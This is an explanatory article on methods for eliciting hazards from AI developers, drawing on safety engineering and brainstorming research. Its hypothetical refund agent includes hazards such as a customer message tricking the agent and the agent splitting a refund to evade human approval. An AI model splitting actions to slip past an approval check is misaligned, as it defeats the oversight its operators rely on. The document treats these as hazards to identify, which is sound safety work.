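# Eliciting hazards from AI developers: structured methods compared with open-ended questions

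## Hazard lists and what makes one good

Hazard identification is the part of safety work in which people list what could go wrong with a system, before anyone estimates how likely or how harmful each item is. Chemical plants, aircraft makers and space programmes have formal procedures for it, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now need to do it too. Developers hold much of the information needed for such a list. They know what they want a product to do, where they took shortcuts and which parts worry them, but they often write little of this down. Elicitation means getting such knowledge and judgement from people by questioning them according to a plan, which may be a single question, "What could go wrong?", or several days of meetings over a diagram of the system. The meetings take far more of the developers' time, so it matters whether they produce a better list, and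 judging that requires a definition of a good list.

### Loss, hazard and failure mode

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system, or affected by it, will not accept, such as a cook being burned while using a gas hob. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if circumstances are bad enough, such as unlit gas collecting in the kitchen. The gas may do no harm if the windows are open, but the cook will be hurt if someone strikes a match. A failure mode is a particular way in which a part, a person or an interaction goes wrong and helps bring about the hazard, such as a safety valve sticking open after a draught has blown out the flame. Elicitation would mean going through the hob's controls with the cook and asking what has happened with each.

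This use of "hazard" follows Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches STPA, a method that starts from a model of who controls what in a system. They say a hazard should describe a state of the whole system that its designers can prevent. At a nuclear plant, the hazard is the escape of radioactive material, because engineers can control that but not the wind or the location of the nearby city. "Brake failure" does not qualify, because it is one possible cause of a hazard (the vehicle comes too close to an obstacle), and a team that starts from one cause easily overlooks the others. "The aircraft is in flight" does not qualify either, because aircraft are meant to fly, even though a flight could end in a loss.

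The same invented AI example illustrates every method from here on. An online shop runs an AI agent, which is a program built on a language model. It can take actions through other software as well as write replies. The agent answers customers, reads their records and issues refunds of up to $200 on its own. A human employee has to approve larger refunds.

A loss is an outcome that the shop or its customers will not accept, such as the shop losing money to fraud or strangers reading customers' addresses. Hazards include "the agent pays refunds that the shop does not owe" and "the agent shows one customer another customer's records". Failure modes are the ways such hazards can arise. For example, the agent may mistake a sentence in a customer's message for an instruction from the shop, or the employee may click through a queue of approvals without reading them. The agent may also split a $390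 refund into two of $195, so that neither request reaches the employee.

With the split refund, each part may work as specified. Leveson and Thomas describe a real case of this on Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No component had failed, so a list of broken parts would not have included the problem.

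Other fields define hazards differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a hazard as a source of potential harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen. *Hazard identification* (2022), from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, NOPSEMA, defines a hazard as a situation that could harm human health or safety, which would exclude the shop's lost money. Two teams with different definitions will write different lists for the same product, and some of the differences will be only in wording.

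### Where the list sits in risk assessment

ISO's *Risk management* (2009), a standard for organisations of any kind, divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation, followed by treatment. Its replacement, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), keeps that order. For the shop, identification ends when someone has written down "the agent pays refunds that the shop does not owe". In analysis, the shop estimates how often this would happen and how much it would cost. In evaluation, it compares the estimate with what it is prepared to tolerate. In treatment, it makes a change, such as lowering the agent's limit to $50 or making the agent check that the returned goods have arrived.

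Each step uses the output of the previous one. If nobody thinks of the split refund, nobody estimates its cost, compares it with a limit or designs a check against it, and the finished assessment looks just as complete without it. According to a note in the 2009 standard, residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, "can contain unidentified risk". Listing a far-fetched hazard does less harm, because an analyst spends some time on it and then drops it.

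*Technical Risk Identification at Program Inception* (Hsu and Weir, 2014) reviewed practice in the American space industry and reported that the problems programmes ran into had often never been on their risk lists, so nobody had applied the tools for managing them. *A hazard missed is a hazard uncontrolled*, a briefing from the safety consultancy Risktec, cites the gas explosion at Longford in Australia and the crash of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, two disasters in which investigators found that poor hazard identification was a root cause. These cases were picked out after the event, so they show that missing a hazard can kill people, but not how often a better method would have caught the hazard.

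Omissions are the more serious error, so NOPSEMA advises operators to identify hazards separately from the later steps, except at very simple facilities, and not to remove a hazard because it seems unlikely. A low estimate of likelihood often rests on the assumption that existing safeguards work, and safeguards deteriorate. The regulator also warns against being reassured by an earlier study that found nothing, since the study may have been inadequate. Similarly, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding no risks through red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, does not show that the risks are low.

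Listing hazards is particularly difficult for AI developers because, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the design of a machine-learning model determines how the model learns but not what it learns. The builders of the shop's agent therefore have to imagine more than the builder of a valve, who can predict much of its behaviour from the drawing. Yet *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) describes AI risk assessment as mostly rating risks already identified. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the median score for risk identification across 12 developers' published safety frameworks was 16%.

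### From an open question to a model of the system

Methods are more or less structured depending on how much the organiser prepares before anyone answers, although people often speak of structured and unstructured methods as two separate categories.

| Form | What the team has in front of it | A question it might face about the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | A description of the product | What could go wrong? |
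| Structured what-if technique (SWIFT) | A short set of prompts, such as "timing" or "amount" | What if a refund goes out before the goods come back? |
| Checklist or taxonomy | A list of known kinds of harm | Could the agent reveal personal data? |
| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | The design in sections, and guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" | At the refund step, how could the agent pay more than the customer paid? |
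| STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) | A diagram of who controls what | In which situations would issuing a refund lead to a hazard? |

Hsu and Weir give "What are you worried about?" and "What keeps you up at night?" as examples of open-ended questions. They class these as experience-based methods, along with brainstorming, checklists and reviews of past programmes. All of these methods work well for hazards that the participants or their predecessors have experienced, but poorly for others. Analysis-based methods start from a document or a model, and their quality depends on that source and on the expertise of whoever reads it. In one such method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the components one by one and lists how each can fail.

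More structure doesn't always improve a search for hazards, because it directs people's attention to some hazards and away from others. NOPSEMA's guidance describes the trade-offs for offshore platforms. A checklist passes on other people's experience, but it may lack hazards peculiar to one facility and it discourages lateral thinking, so the regulator would use it only as a final check. HAZOP gives a detailed picture of how a process can depart from its design, but because the team works section by section, it may miss hazards that arise from interactions between sections. What-if questions give less detail but make those interactions easier to find. Ziosi and colleagues relay a similar worry that taxonomies of AI risk can convey a false sense of completeness. A long, fully completed form is likewise persuasive even if it left out important hazards.

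NOPSEMA also thinks that a simple brainstorming session around guide words will find most of the hazards at many facilities. The guidance note gives no figures for this, so the claim counts as a regulator's judgment from experience with oil and gas platforms, which are much more familiar systems than AI agents.

### Changing the question or dividing the system

Organisers can add structure by changing how people think about the question or by giving them a map of the system. Pre-mortems and red-team brainstorming do only the first. In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the team that the project has already failed and asks for the reasons. In red-team brainstorming, people take the part of an adversary or critic and list ways to make the system cause harm, without testing it. Without a map, a team playing fraudsters could spend its whole hour on stolen refunds and never mention the tired employee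 who approves them.

In HAZOP and STPA, the team instead divides the design into sections or maps its lines of control, then asks a fixed set of questions about each part. Someone will reach the employee's approval step because it is on the diagram, but the procedure cannot make the team willing to believe that the step might go wrong. NOPSEMA describes a "corporate blindness" in which companies and individuals assume that their systems and procedures always work as intended. A team with this assumption can go through every guide word and answer "not credible" each time.

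Methods that change people's viewpoint help those who know about a problem but would not otherwise think of it or say it, while methods that divide up the system help those who would speak up but have forgotten part of the product. A team can do both, for instance by playing the adversary at each arrow of a control diagram. Because the two kinds of method address different problems, an experiment showing that pre-mortems beat an open question is hardly evidence about HAZOP, even though both are called structured methods.

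### Five measures of a list

The easiest thing to measure is the number of items. A more telling measure is coverage, the share of the hazards that really exist which the list contains. If *H* is the set of real hazards and *A* is the set of real hazards on a team's list, then

coverage = |*A*| / |*H*|

where the bars mean "the number of items in". Overlap is the share of hazards that two lists have in common:

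overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

that is, the hazards on both lists divided by the hazards on at least one.

Suppose the shop's agent has 40 real hazards. One team lists 12 of them and another lists 10, with 4 in common, so their coverage is 30% and 25%. Together they list 18 different hazards, so the overlap is 4/18, or 22%, and the merged list covers 45%. If they had shared 9 hazards, the overlap would have been 69% and the merged list would have covered only about a third. Low overlap therefore makes a second team or method worth adding. It also means that both teams, if competent, have probably missed many hazards. Some writers divide the number of shared hazards by the length of one list, which would give 33% or 40% here, so overlap figures from different studies are comparable only if the denominators match.

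Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has *H*. Hsu and Weir say that identifying every risk is impractical and that completeness has no absolute measure. Researchers use a reference list instead. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), for example, compares risks that developers reported with 967 risks from published frameworks and 869 recorded incidents. These references also have gaps. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports and may favour whatever drew public attention. The databases also leave out hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. Researchers can estimate how many hazards are missing from all the lists, which is relevant to deciding when to stop looking.

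The fourth measure is importance, which combines how much harm the listed hazards could do with how likely that harm is. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* measures this by giving each hazard a risk index. NOPSEMA has operators screen for events that could kill several people. A list of five hazards that includes the leak of every customer's records may be more useful to the shop than a list of thirty that omits it. A team should rate hazards after the list is closed, because if it rates them as it goes, it will start discarding items too early.

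The last measure is the time a method takes, in person-hours. Five developers who each spend twenty minutes answering an e-mail use less than two person-hours. The same five in a two-day workshop, at seven hours a day, use 70, not counting the time spent preparing diagrams and checking the record. If the workshop yields three times as many hazards, the reason may simply be that the developers had longer to think. A fair comparison gives both methods the same time, or at least reports the hours.

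### Why the count misleads

Most comparisons of methods report the number of items first, because counting requires no expertise. According to Hsu and Weir, a count shows little more than that somebody has tried to identify risks.

Duplicates inflate the number of items on a hazard list. The AI Incident Database drew the 869 incidents above from 4,406 media reports, about five per incident. Developers answering separately will also describe one hazard in several wordings, and someone has to decide which descriptions match. Vague and trivial items inflate the number too. NOPSEMA gives the example of "corrosion", which may be of little use until the team records where the metal could corrode, under what conditions and how fast. "The AI makes a mistake" would be a similarly vague item on the shop's list.

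Splitting is harder, because there is often no correct level of detail. "The agent refunds an order twice", "the agent refunds goods that never came back" and "the agent refunds the wrong customer" could be three hazards, or three routes to one hazard, paying refunds that the shop does not owe. Leveson and Thomas would combine them at the start. They suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards for a whole system and leaving the detail to later steps, on the grounds that a longer, more detailed list is harder to review and makes gaps harder to see. An STPA team that follows this advice has a short list of hazards and perhaps a very long list of ways to reach them, so its score against another method depends on which list the researcher counts. Hsu and Weir warn that one large combined risk can hide its components, and that many small ones can hide the connections between them.

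A count of hazards is informative only after someone has put the lists at the same level of detail, merged duplicates and removed items too vague to act on. That person should not know which method produced which item, because each decision to merge or split items changes the count.

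## Asking developers an open question

An organiser who asks developers an open question still has to decide whether they answer alone or together, aloud or on paper, and whether they see each other's answers. These choices affect how long the exercise takes and, as experiments on brainstorming show, how many ideas it produces.

### Four ways to ask

In a one-on-one interview, the interviewer can follow up on answers that sound incomplete. If a developer of the shop's agent says that the refund code is "a bit fragile", the interviewer can ask what broke last time and who noticed. The developer may also admit to a shortcut that they would not mention in front of a manager. But each hour of a developer's time also takes an hour of the interviewer's, and the engineer who knows the payment system doesn't hear what the engineer who knows the language model says, so they can't correct it.

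A group brainstorm puts everyone in one room for an hour or so. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) summarises the usual rules, which come from a 1957 book by Osborn: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on what others have said and do not criticise. People can correct and prompt each other on the spot, but only one can speak at a time, and a talkative or senior person can take up most of the hour.

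The developers can instead write their own lists in silence, and the organiser then pools the lists and deletes duplicates. Psychologists call people who work this way a "nominal group", because they are a group in name only. Fifteen minutes each is enough for a first list, and nobody has to wait for a turn. The written items tend to be terse, though, and the organiser may have to ask what "refund bug" means.

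A Delphi survey adds feedback to the written answers. A coordinator collects the lists, removes the names, sends the merged version back and asks for additions and comments, usually for two or three rounds. This lets a junior developer contradict the chief engineer anonymously. The process often takes several weeks, and some people stop replying between rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s for forecasting, where the aim is often to bring experts' estimates closer together. Agreement is much less useful in a hazard list. An item that only one person thought of may be a hazard everyone else missed, so the coordinator should keep it through every round.

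### Why talking groups produce fewer ideas

Osborn claimed that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958 by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. The pooled lists of four people working alone contained nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups' lists. People working separately also did better in 18 of the 22 experiments of this kind that Diehl and Stroebe tabulated. The other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference.

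Diehl and Stroebe then tested three explanations. The first was that group members may free ride, making less effort because nobody will know who contributed what. They asked 48 school pupils, alone or in fours, how to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers", and told some that they would assess each person's ideas and others that they would assess only the pooled result. With personal assessment, four pupils working alone produced 84 different ideas between them, and a talking group produced 32. With collective assessment, the figures were 65 and 24. Free riding had some effect, but whether pupils worked alone or talked in a group accounted for about 83% of the variation in output, and the type of assessment for about 8%. Each condition had only three groups, but the gap between working alone and talking was far too large to be due to chance.

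The second possible explanation for the poor results of groups was fear of being judged. Students who brainstormed alone averaged about 47 ideas per topic, but only about 26 if they believed that judges were listening behind a mirror or that psychology classes would watch the recording. If this fear were the cause, an audience should reduce output more for people working alone than for groups, whose members already have an audience in each other. A third experiment found no such difference.

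The remaining explanation was production blocking, the effect of having to take turns. In their fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe varied blocking directly and found that it accounted for most of the loss. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming* (1992), a thesis that tested 171 students in groups of three, likewise found that blocking reduced the number of ideas and that outside evaluation had no significant effect. People waiting their turn may forget an idea or decide that it no longer seems worth saying, and listening to others may interrupt their own thinking. These explanations seem more likely than a shortage of time, since the pupils' groups had voiced more than 90% of their ideas after 10 to 12 of their 15 minutes.

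Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, pooled the results of the earlier studies and found losses in quantity and quality. The losses were larger in bigger groups and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder rather than writing them down. According to Stroebe and Diehl, even the best remedies for blocking have only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone. They think people still believe in group discussion because of an "illusion of group effectivity".

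These results may not fully apply to developers. The pupils all knew roughly the same things about guest workers, whereas the shop's developers know different parts of the product. When the payments engineer mentions that a refund takes two days to appear, a colleague may realise that the agent could refund an impatient customer twice. Experiments on general topics are poor evidence of how often such exchanges happen. The shop can make room for them with little extra effort by having its developers write in silence first and then discuss the pooled list.

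### A first list for the shop's agent

Suppose that five developers do this and, after removing duplicates, have nine items:

1. The agent invents a returns policy that the shop does not have.
2. A customer's message tricks the agent into paying a refund.
3. The agent shows one customer another customer's records.
4. The agent refunds the wrong amount.
5. The agent refunds the same order twice.
6. The agent insults a customer.
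7. The payment service goes down halfway through a refund.
8. The supplier updates the language model and the agent starts to behave differently.
9. Someone steals an employee's password and approves large refunds.

This invented list is a reasonable start, although it mixes hazards with their causes. Every item begins with a malfunction or an attack, and most are about the agent itself. The list mentions the employee only as the victim of a thief.

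*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes several routes to disaster that experts tend to overlook, and some fit the gaps in this list well. One is human error, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems. At the shop, the employee may approve refunds without reading them. Another is people's response to safety measures. Dams and levees encourage building on flood plains, so floods become rarer but cost more in total. The shop's managers might similarly stop auditing refunds below $200 because the limit makes them look harmless.

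Experts also overlook single causes that disable several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. If the shop's employee decides on large refunds by reading the agent's summary, one misread order can defeat both the agent's check and the employee's. Slow, cumulative effects, such as overpaying every refund by $3, are also easy to miss.

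The developers also left out cases where the agent wrongly refuses a refund. They work for the shop, so they thought mainly about the shop losing money, but a customer who is owed a refund and doesn't get it also loses money.

### Why the gaps go unnoticed

People who review such a list are poor at judging how much is missing. The best-known evidence is a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, which Slovic and colleagues also describe. It used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure to its possible causes, for a car that would not start. The full diagram had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category.

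Some participants received a diagram with three of the six branches removed. The instructions warned them that the categories shown probably did not cover everything. If they had allowed for what was missing, they would have added the deleted branches' share to "all other problems". The expected shares below are sums of the estimates from people who saw the full diagram.

| Participants | Deleted branches | Expected share for "all other problems" | Share they gave it |
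|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students shifted most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first group, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, "almost as insensitive" to the deletions. That is slightly harsh, because the mechanics gave "all other problems" about half of its expected share, while students with the same diagram gave it less than a third. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who know more are less biased by a shortened diagram but still do not fully correct for it.

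Slovic and colleagues explain such errors by availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. Once a branch is deleted, people no longer have it to prompt them to think of examples. But the errors could also have occurred because participants trusted whoever drew the diagram to include the important causes, or because they assigned some of the missing causes to a remaining branch. For instance, a flat battery caused by a faulty switch could fit under more than one branch.

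Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations by varying how credible the diagram's cover story was and by observing separately how people came up with causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad source of error and ambiguous categories added to it, but none of the underestimate came from trust in the diagram.

The five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* suggest instead that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. "All other problems" would then start at one in seven on the full diagram and at one in four on a shortened one, whichever branches were missing. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment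 under uncertainty*, supported the general effect but found that it depended more on context than expected.

The disagreement matters for hazard lists because, although starting from equal shares would also distort people's estimates of how much is missing, only availability can stop them from thinking of a hazard. Russo and Kolzow's experiment is therefore the most relevant to elicitation, since people in it produced causes as well as rating them. On either account, the shop learns little by showing its developers the nine items and asking whether the list is complete.

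### Hazards that a list of functions does not reach

The best argument for open questions, which so far have seemed to take little effort but miss hazards, comes from air traffic control. De Jong (2004) wrote *Guidelines for the identification of hazards* for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, based on work at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. Under EUROCONTROL's existing method, a team started with a system's functions, asked how each could fail or degrade, and then asked what hazards would follow. De Jong argues that this method cannot be relied on to find every hazard, however carefully a team applies it.

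Some hazards arise while a system works well. For example, controllers may come to rely too much on an alarm that has never failed. Other hazards have nothing to do with the system's functions, such as a pilot losing track of where the aircraft is. Hazards can also be missed because the description of the functions is incomplete, since people sometimes discover that a system was doing a job only when it stops. De Jong calls hazards of these kinds "functionally unimaginable", or "unimaginable" for short, because they can't be found by working from functions to failures to hazards. The name is a little misleading, since pilots and controllers can imagine them easily.

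The shop could have the same problem. Before it had an agent, its clerks may have noticed when the same person claimed refunds under three names. If nobody wrote this down as part of their job, it will not be on the list of functions the agent took over, and no one will ask how it could fail. A former clerk might mention it within minutes.

De Jong's main example is a large airport where taxiing aircraft would have to cross a runway in use. The airport's air traffic service planned to rely on a single controller for all traffic around the runway and on an alarm that detected intruding aircraft. Two brainstorming sessions, along with database searches, produced about 100 hazards. Some were obvious from the functions, such as an alarm that sounds too late. Others were less obvious, such as a pilot who gets lost among complicated taxiways and enters the runway without meaning to cross it.

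In the risk assessment that followed, the largest risks came from this second kind of hazard. Even a perfect alarm and a perfect controller would not have reduced those risks much. The later design had fewer crossings and simpler taxiways, and it did not include an alarm.

The case shows that hazards outside the list of functions can matter a great deal, but it is weaker evidence for brainstorming as the way to find them. De Jong does not report a functional session on the same runway, so the claim that one would have missed these hazards is an expert's judgement. One of the three surprising hazards among the published examples, a pilot on the wrong radio frequency who eventually takes off independently, came from an incident database, not the brainstorm. The argument is also aimed at methods that look for failures of functions, and it applies less to a method that also covers when a correctly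 working function could be unsafe.

### De Jong's rules and the evidence for them

De Jong's two basic rules are to name as many hazards as possible and not to criticise or analyse any of them during the session. Analysing one hazard can take longer than the whole session, and safety analysts can do it later. Criticism makes people cautious, and De Jong would rather have 100 hazards, five of them badly worded, than 20 perfect ones.

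A typical session has four half-hour parts with ten-minute breaks between them. The breaks matter because people who think they have run out of hazards are often only stuck on one type. De Jong recommends four to six people at most, including a pilot, a controller, a moderator and a note-taker. Larger groups should split into pairs, start with five or ten minutes of silent writing, or pass sheets of paper round the table, with each person adding a hazard until a sheet has four. NLR has sometimes offered a bottle of wine for the most creative hazard and another for the last. De Jong also recommends brainstorming before any functional session, since participants who have just spent hours on failures will keep thinking of failures.

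These rules are based on NLR's experience and on the research of the psychologist Bernard Nijstad, whom de Jong consulted. Experiments on blocking provide good support for the advice on small groups and silent writing. Aiming for quantity also has some support. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, people with more ideas also had more good ones (a correlation of 0.82), although their ideas were no better on average.

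The ban on criticism has more mixed support. The students Diehl and Stroebe tested held back ideas when they expected to be judged, but fear of judgement did not explain why groups did worse than individuals. A better reason for the ban may be that people choose badly while they are still listing ideas. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) reports that people selecting among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. Developers who select hazards as they list them might similarly drop strange ones in favour of familiar ones, though that experiment was not about hazards.

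NLR's sessions are also partly structured. The moderator prepares categories of hazard beforehand, from databases and a trial brainstorm, and mentions a category when the group has neglected it. The moderator should not name a specific hazard, because that narrows people's thinking. If the sessions work well, these prompts may be part of the reason, and asking only "What could go wrong?" may work less well.

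De Jong's rule about who takes part causes the most trouble for an AI company. He insists that the pilot and the controller must not have helped to develop the operation, because people generally cannot play devil's advocate against their own design. Their superiors should not attend either. No experiment in the guidelines tests this rule. The shop could follow it by inviting the employee who approves refunds and a clerk who used to issue them. Neither could tell the organiser which tests the developers skipped or what the agent's instructions leave out, so the shop would still have to question the developers.

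## How developers' optimism shapes the list

The shop still has to question the developers whom de Jong would leave out, so it helps to know which way their lists will err. People usually describe developers as optimistic, but they use that word for three different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Developers may misjudge the danger because of what psychologists call unrealistic optimism, the belief that a misfortune is less likely to happen to oneself than to similar people. For example, a developer may accept that fraudsters trick many AI agents but still believe that their own agent will resist them. Because their careers, money and pride depend on the product, developers may also have a motive to play down its faults or blame somebody else for them. Even a developer who sees the danger and gains nothing by hiding it may keep quiet under social pressure, for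 example when the launch is days away and nobody else has objected.

| Problem | Likely effect on the list | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | Low ratings, and some hazards that nobody thinks of | "A customer tricks the agent" is there, with the rating "very unlikely" |
| Motive | Causes outside the team | "The supplier's model misreads orders", though the team never tested orders with several items |
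| Social pressure | Missing items that people mention in private | An engineer tells a friend that the launch is too early, but nobody writes it down |

An item could be missing because of any of these problems, and the organiser can rarely tell which from a single list. The organiser can learn more by changing the conditions under which developers answer. If an item appears once the answers are anonymous, the developer who listed it probably knew about it all along. Developers who notice it only when they discuss a rival's agent had probably misjudged their own.

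### Why people expect their own work to go well

The best-known research on this kind of misjudgement concerns time. *Backward planning* defines the planning fallacy as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) investigated its causes in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. According to *Planning fallacy*, a page on the website Changing Minds, they asked students how long a thesis would take. The students forecast 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, which is 64% longer. In another study by Buehler and colleagues, which Brunnermeier et al. (2008) summarise in *The Planning Fallacy*, more than 100 psychology students named two tasks they expected to finish within a week, predicted when they would finish and said how confident they were.

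Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated their own completion times, but not other people's, across academic and everyday tasks. When predicting, people pictured the plan unfolding and paid little attention to past experience. They also explained past delays in ways that made the delays seem irrelevant to the next task.

A developer of the shop's agent could go through the same steps. They would picture the customer writing in, the agent checking the order and the money going out. They might remember that the shop's previous chatbot promised discounts that did not exist, but blame the older model and not doubt the new one. This is an inference, since Buehler and colleagues studied how people predict completion times, not hazards.

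Software managers' risk ratings show the same pattern. For *A Framework for Identifying Software Project Risk*, Keil, Cule and colleagues (1998) ran Delphi panels with more than 40 experienced project managers in Finland, Hong Kong and the United States. All three panels picked the same 11 risks as important, and the top three were weak commitment from senior management, weak commitment from users and misunderstood requirements. Only one of the 11, the introduction of new technology, was technical, and its rating was not particularly high. The managers gave moderate ratings to risks in their own execution of the project, such as poor estimates and badly defined responsibilities, because they believed they had these under reasonable control.

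Keil and colleagues warn managers not to become complacent about these risks, but the moderate ratings do not prove that managers are complacent. Managers may be right to worry most about risks that no manager can control. The researchers also relied partly on their own experience to decide which risks were controllable.

Inexperience can also lead to low ratings, even without self-flattery. In *Analyzing and Calibrating Risk Assessment by Software Developers*, Murakami, Tsunoda and Campos (2022) asked 69 professionals at a Japanese software conference to rate the impact of two risks, failure to gain users' commitment and poor staffing, from 1 to 10. The 22 who had rarely encountered the first risk rated it 6.4 on average, while the 18 who had often encountered it rated it 8.6. Years in the profession (18 on average) made little difference. Ratings of poor staffing showed no such gap, but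 only five people had rarely encountered that risk.

The gap for users' commitment could also arise because the problem does more damage at the companies where it is common. Even so, few developers are likely to have watched fraudsters exploit an AI agent for months, and those who haven't may rate that hazard too low. The shop could ask each person who rates a hazard whether they have seen it happen.

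### When a longer list makes people more confident

Jørgensen, in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* (2010), found signs that developers who write down more risks become more optimistic rather than more cautious. The idea came from a 2004 experiment by Sanna and Schwarz, in which students who listed 12 ways to fail an exam predicted better results than students who listed three.

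In four experiments, Jørgensen randomly divided software professionals into two groups. One group named a single risk or up to three, and the other searched for more. Immediately afterwards, the developers in the first three experiments estimated how many hours they would need to build a small system and how likely the project was to succeed. In the fourth, project managers estimated the chance that next year's edition of the conference they were attending would succeed.

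| Participants | Average number of risks | Median estimate, hours | Median chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers, Ukraine | 2.5 or 3.0 | 160 or 150 | 80% or 80% |
| 49 developers, Vietnam | 1.0 or 3.4 | 120 or 80 | 80% or 85% |
| 50 developers, Poland | 1.0 or 4.1 | 316 or 200 | 70% or 80% |
| 29 project managers, Norway | 2.9 or 7.9 | not asked | 55% or 70% |

In each cell, the second figure belongs to the group that searched for more risks. This group's lower estimates were probably also less accurate, since four companies that had earlier built the system from the Polish experiment took a median of about 700 hours. The group also rated its own skill more highly. In the Vietnamese experiment, 79% of its members called themselves good or very good at this kind of work, compared with 60% of the other group.

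None of the differences in hours is statistically significant on its own. The one-sided p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if the search had no effect, run from 0.09 to 0.3. Stouffer's method, a standard way to pool independent tests, gives a combined p-value of about 0.06 for the three sets of hours and 0.02 for the four sets of success estimates. The effect on confidence is therefore probably real, but these experiments provide little evidence of its size.

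Jørgensen discusses several explanations and cannot rule any of them out. Working on risks may make people feel in control of them. People also tend to start with the worst risk and end with a mild one, and the last item may weigh heavily in their overall impression. In the Polish experiment, 15 of the 25 developers who searched longer rated their first risk as high severity, but only three rated their last risk that way. Finally, people may notice how hard it is to think of another risk and conclude that few are left.

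This is a problem for any method meant to produce more items. Suppose the shop's team uses a structured method and lists 60 hazards instead of nine, but the last 20 are minor, such as a late confirmation e-mail. The team may leave the meeting more eager to launch than if it had stopped at nine.

The experiments are limited evidence about safety judgements. Jørgensen deliberately chose simple systems in which a longer search was unlikely to turn up an important new risk. A search that does find one, such as the split refund, might well alarm people. The participants also worked under time pressure and gave their estimates straight after listing the risks. Those estimates were forecasts of working hours, which are only loosely similar to judgements of safety.

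Adding items to a list may also fail to change what people do. *The Impact of Risk Checklists on Project Manager's Risk Perception* (Li, 2013) cites an earlier finding that checklists helped managers identify more risks, but that the number they identified did not correlate significantly with their decisions. Li, who also co-wrote *The influence of checklists and roles on software practitioner risk perception* (Keil, Li and colleagues, 2008), suggests that some risks may count for much more than others when managers decide. If so, describing one serious hazard in plain words could affect decisions more than adding 30 items.

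Jørgensen proposes a way to stop developers' feeling of risk from influencing the total. Developers first estimate the hours for a project without serious problems, then add hours for each risk, and finally add a margin for risks that nobody has identified. The shop could do the same with money, for example $900 a month for double refunds, $2,500 for tricked refunds and a further sum for hazards missing from the list. Adding a hazard can then raise the total but never lower it. Jørgensen had seen some experienced managers estimate this way, but the four experiments did not test it.

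### What developers know but do not write down

People also keep quiet about dangers they have judged correctly. *Confronting the brutal facts*, an article from the Project Management Institute (PMI), describes a manager who privately doubted that a team could keep up its laborious planning system, but refused to ask the team about it. Social ties may distort estimates too. Jørgensen and Grimstad found more bias in software effort estimates from people who put more emphasis on relationships and social context, according to the research blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2012). The researchers suggest that such people may feel more need to give socially desirable answers.

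AI companies also have legal and commercial reasons for silence. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews with eight people who worked on or taught about complex systems, including the safety lead of a large autonomous vehicle company. Interviewees said that it is mainly regulated industries that use formal hazard analysis, that others often skip it because it seems slow, and that some organisations avoid looking for hazards so that they can't be held responsible for knowing about them. One interviewee said that colleagues left a designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Another complained that engineers withheld details from a safety team they considered not technical enough.

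Eight interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and the researchers found their participants through personal contacts. Eight of the 37 people they approached agreed to take part, and two of those eight asked to see the questions first so that they could get approval to talk. Martelaro and colleagues think the subject is sensitive because knowing about a risk can create liability.

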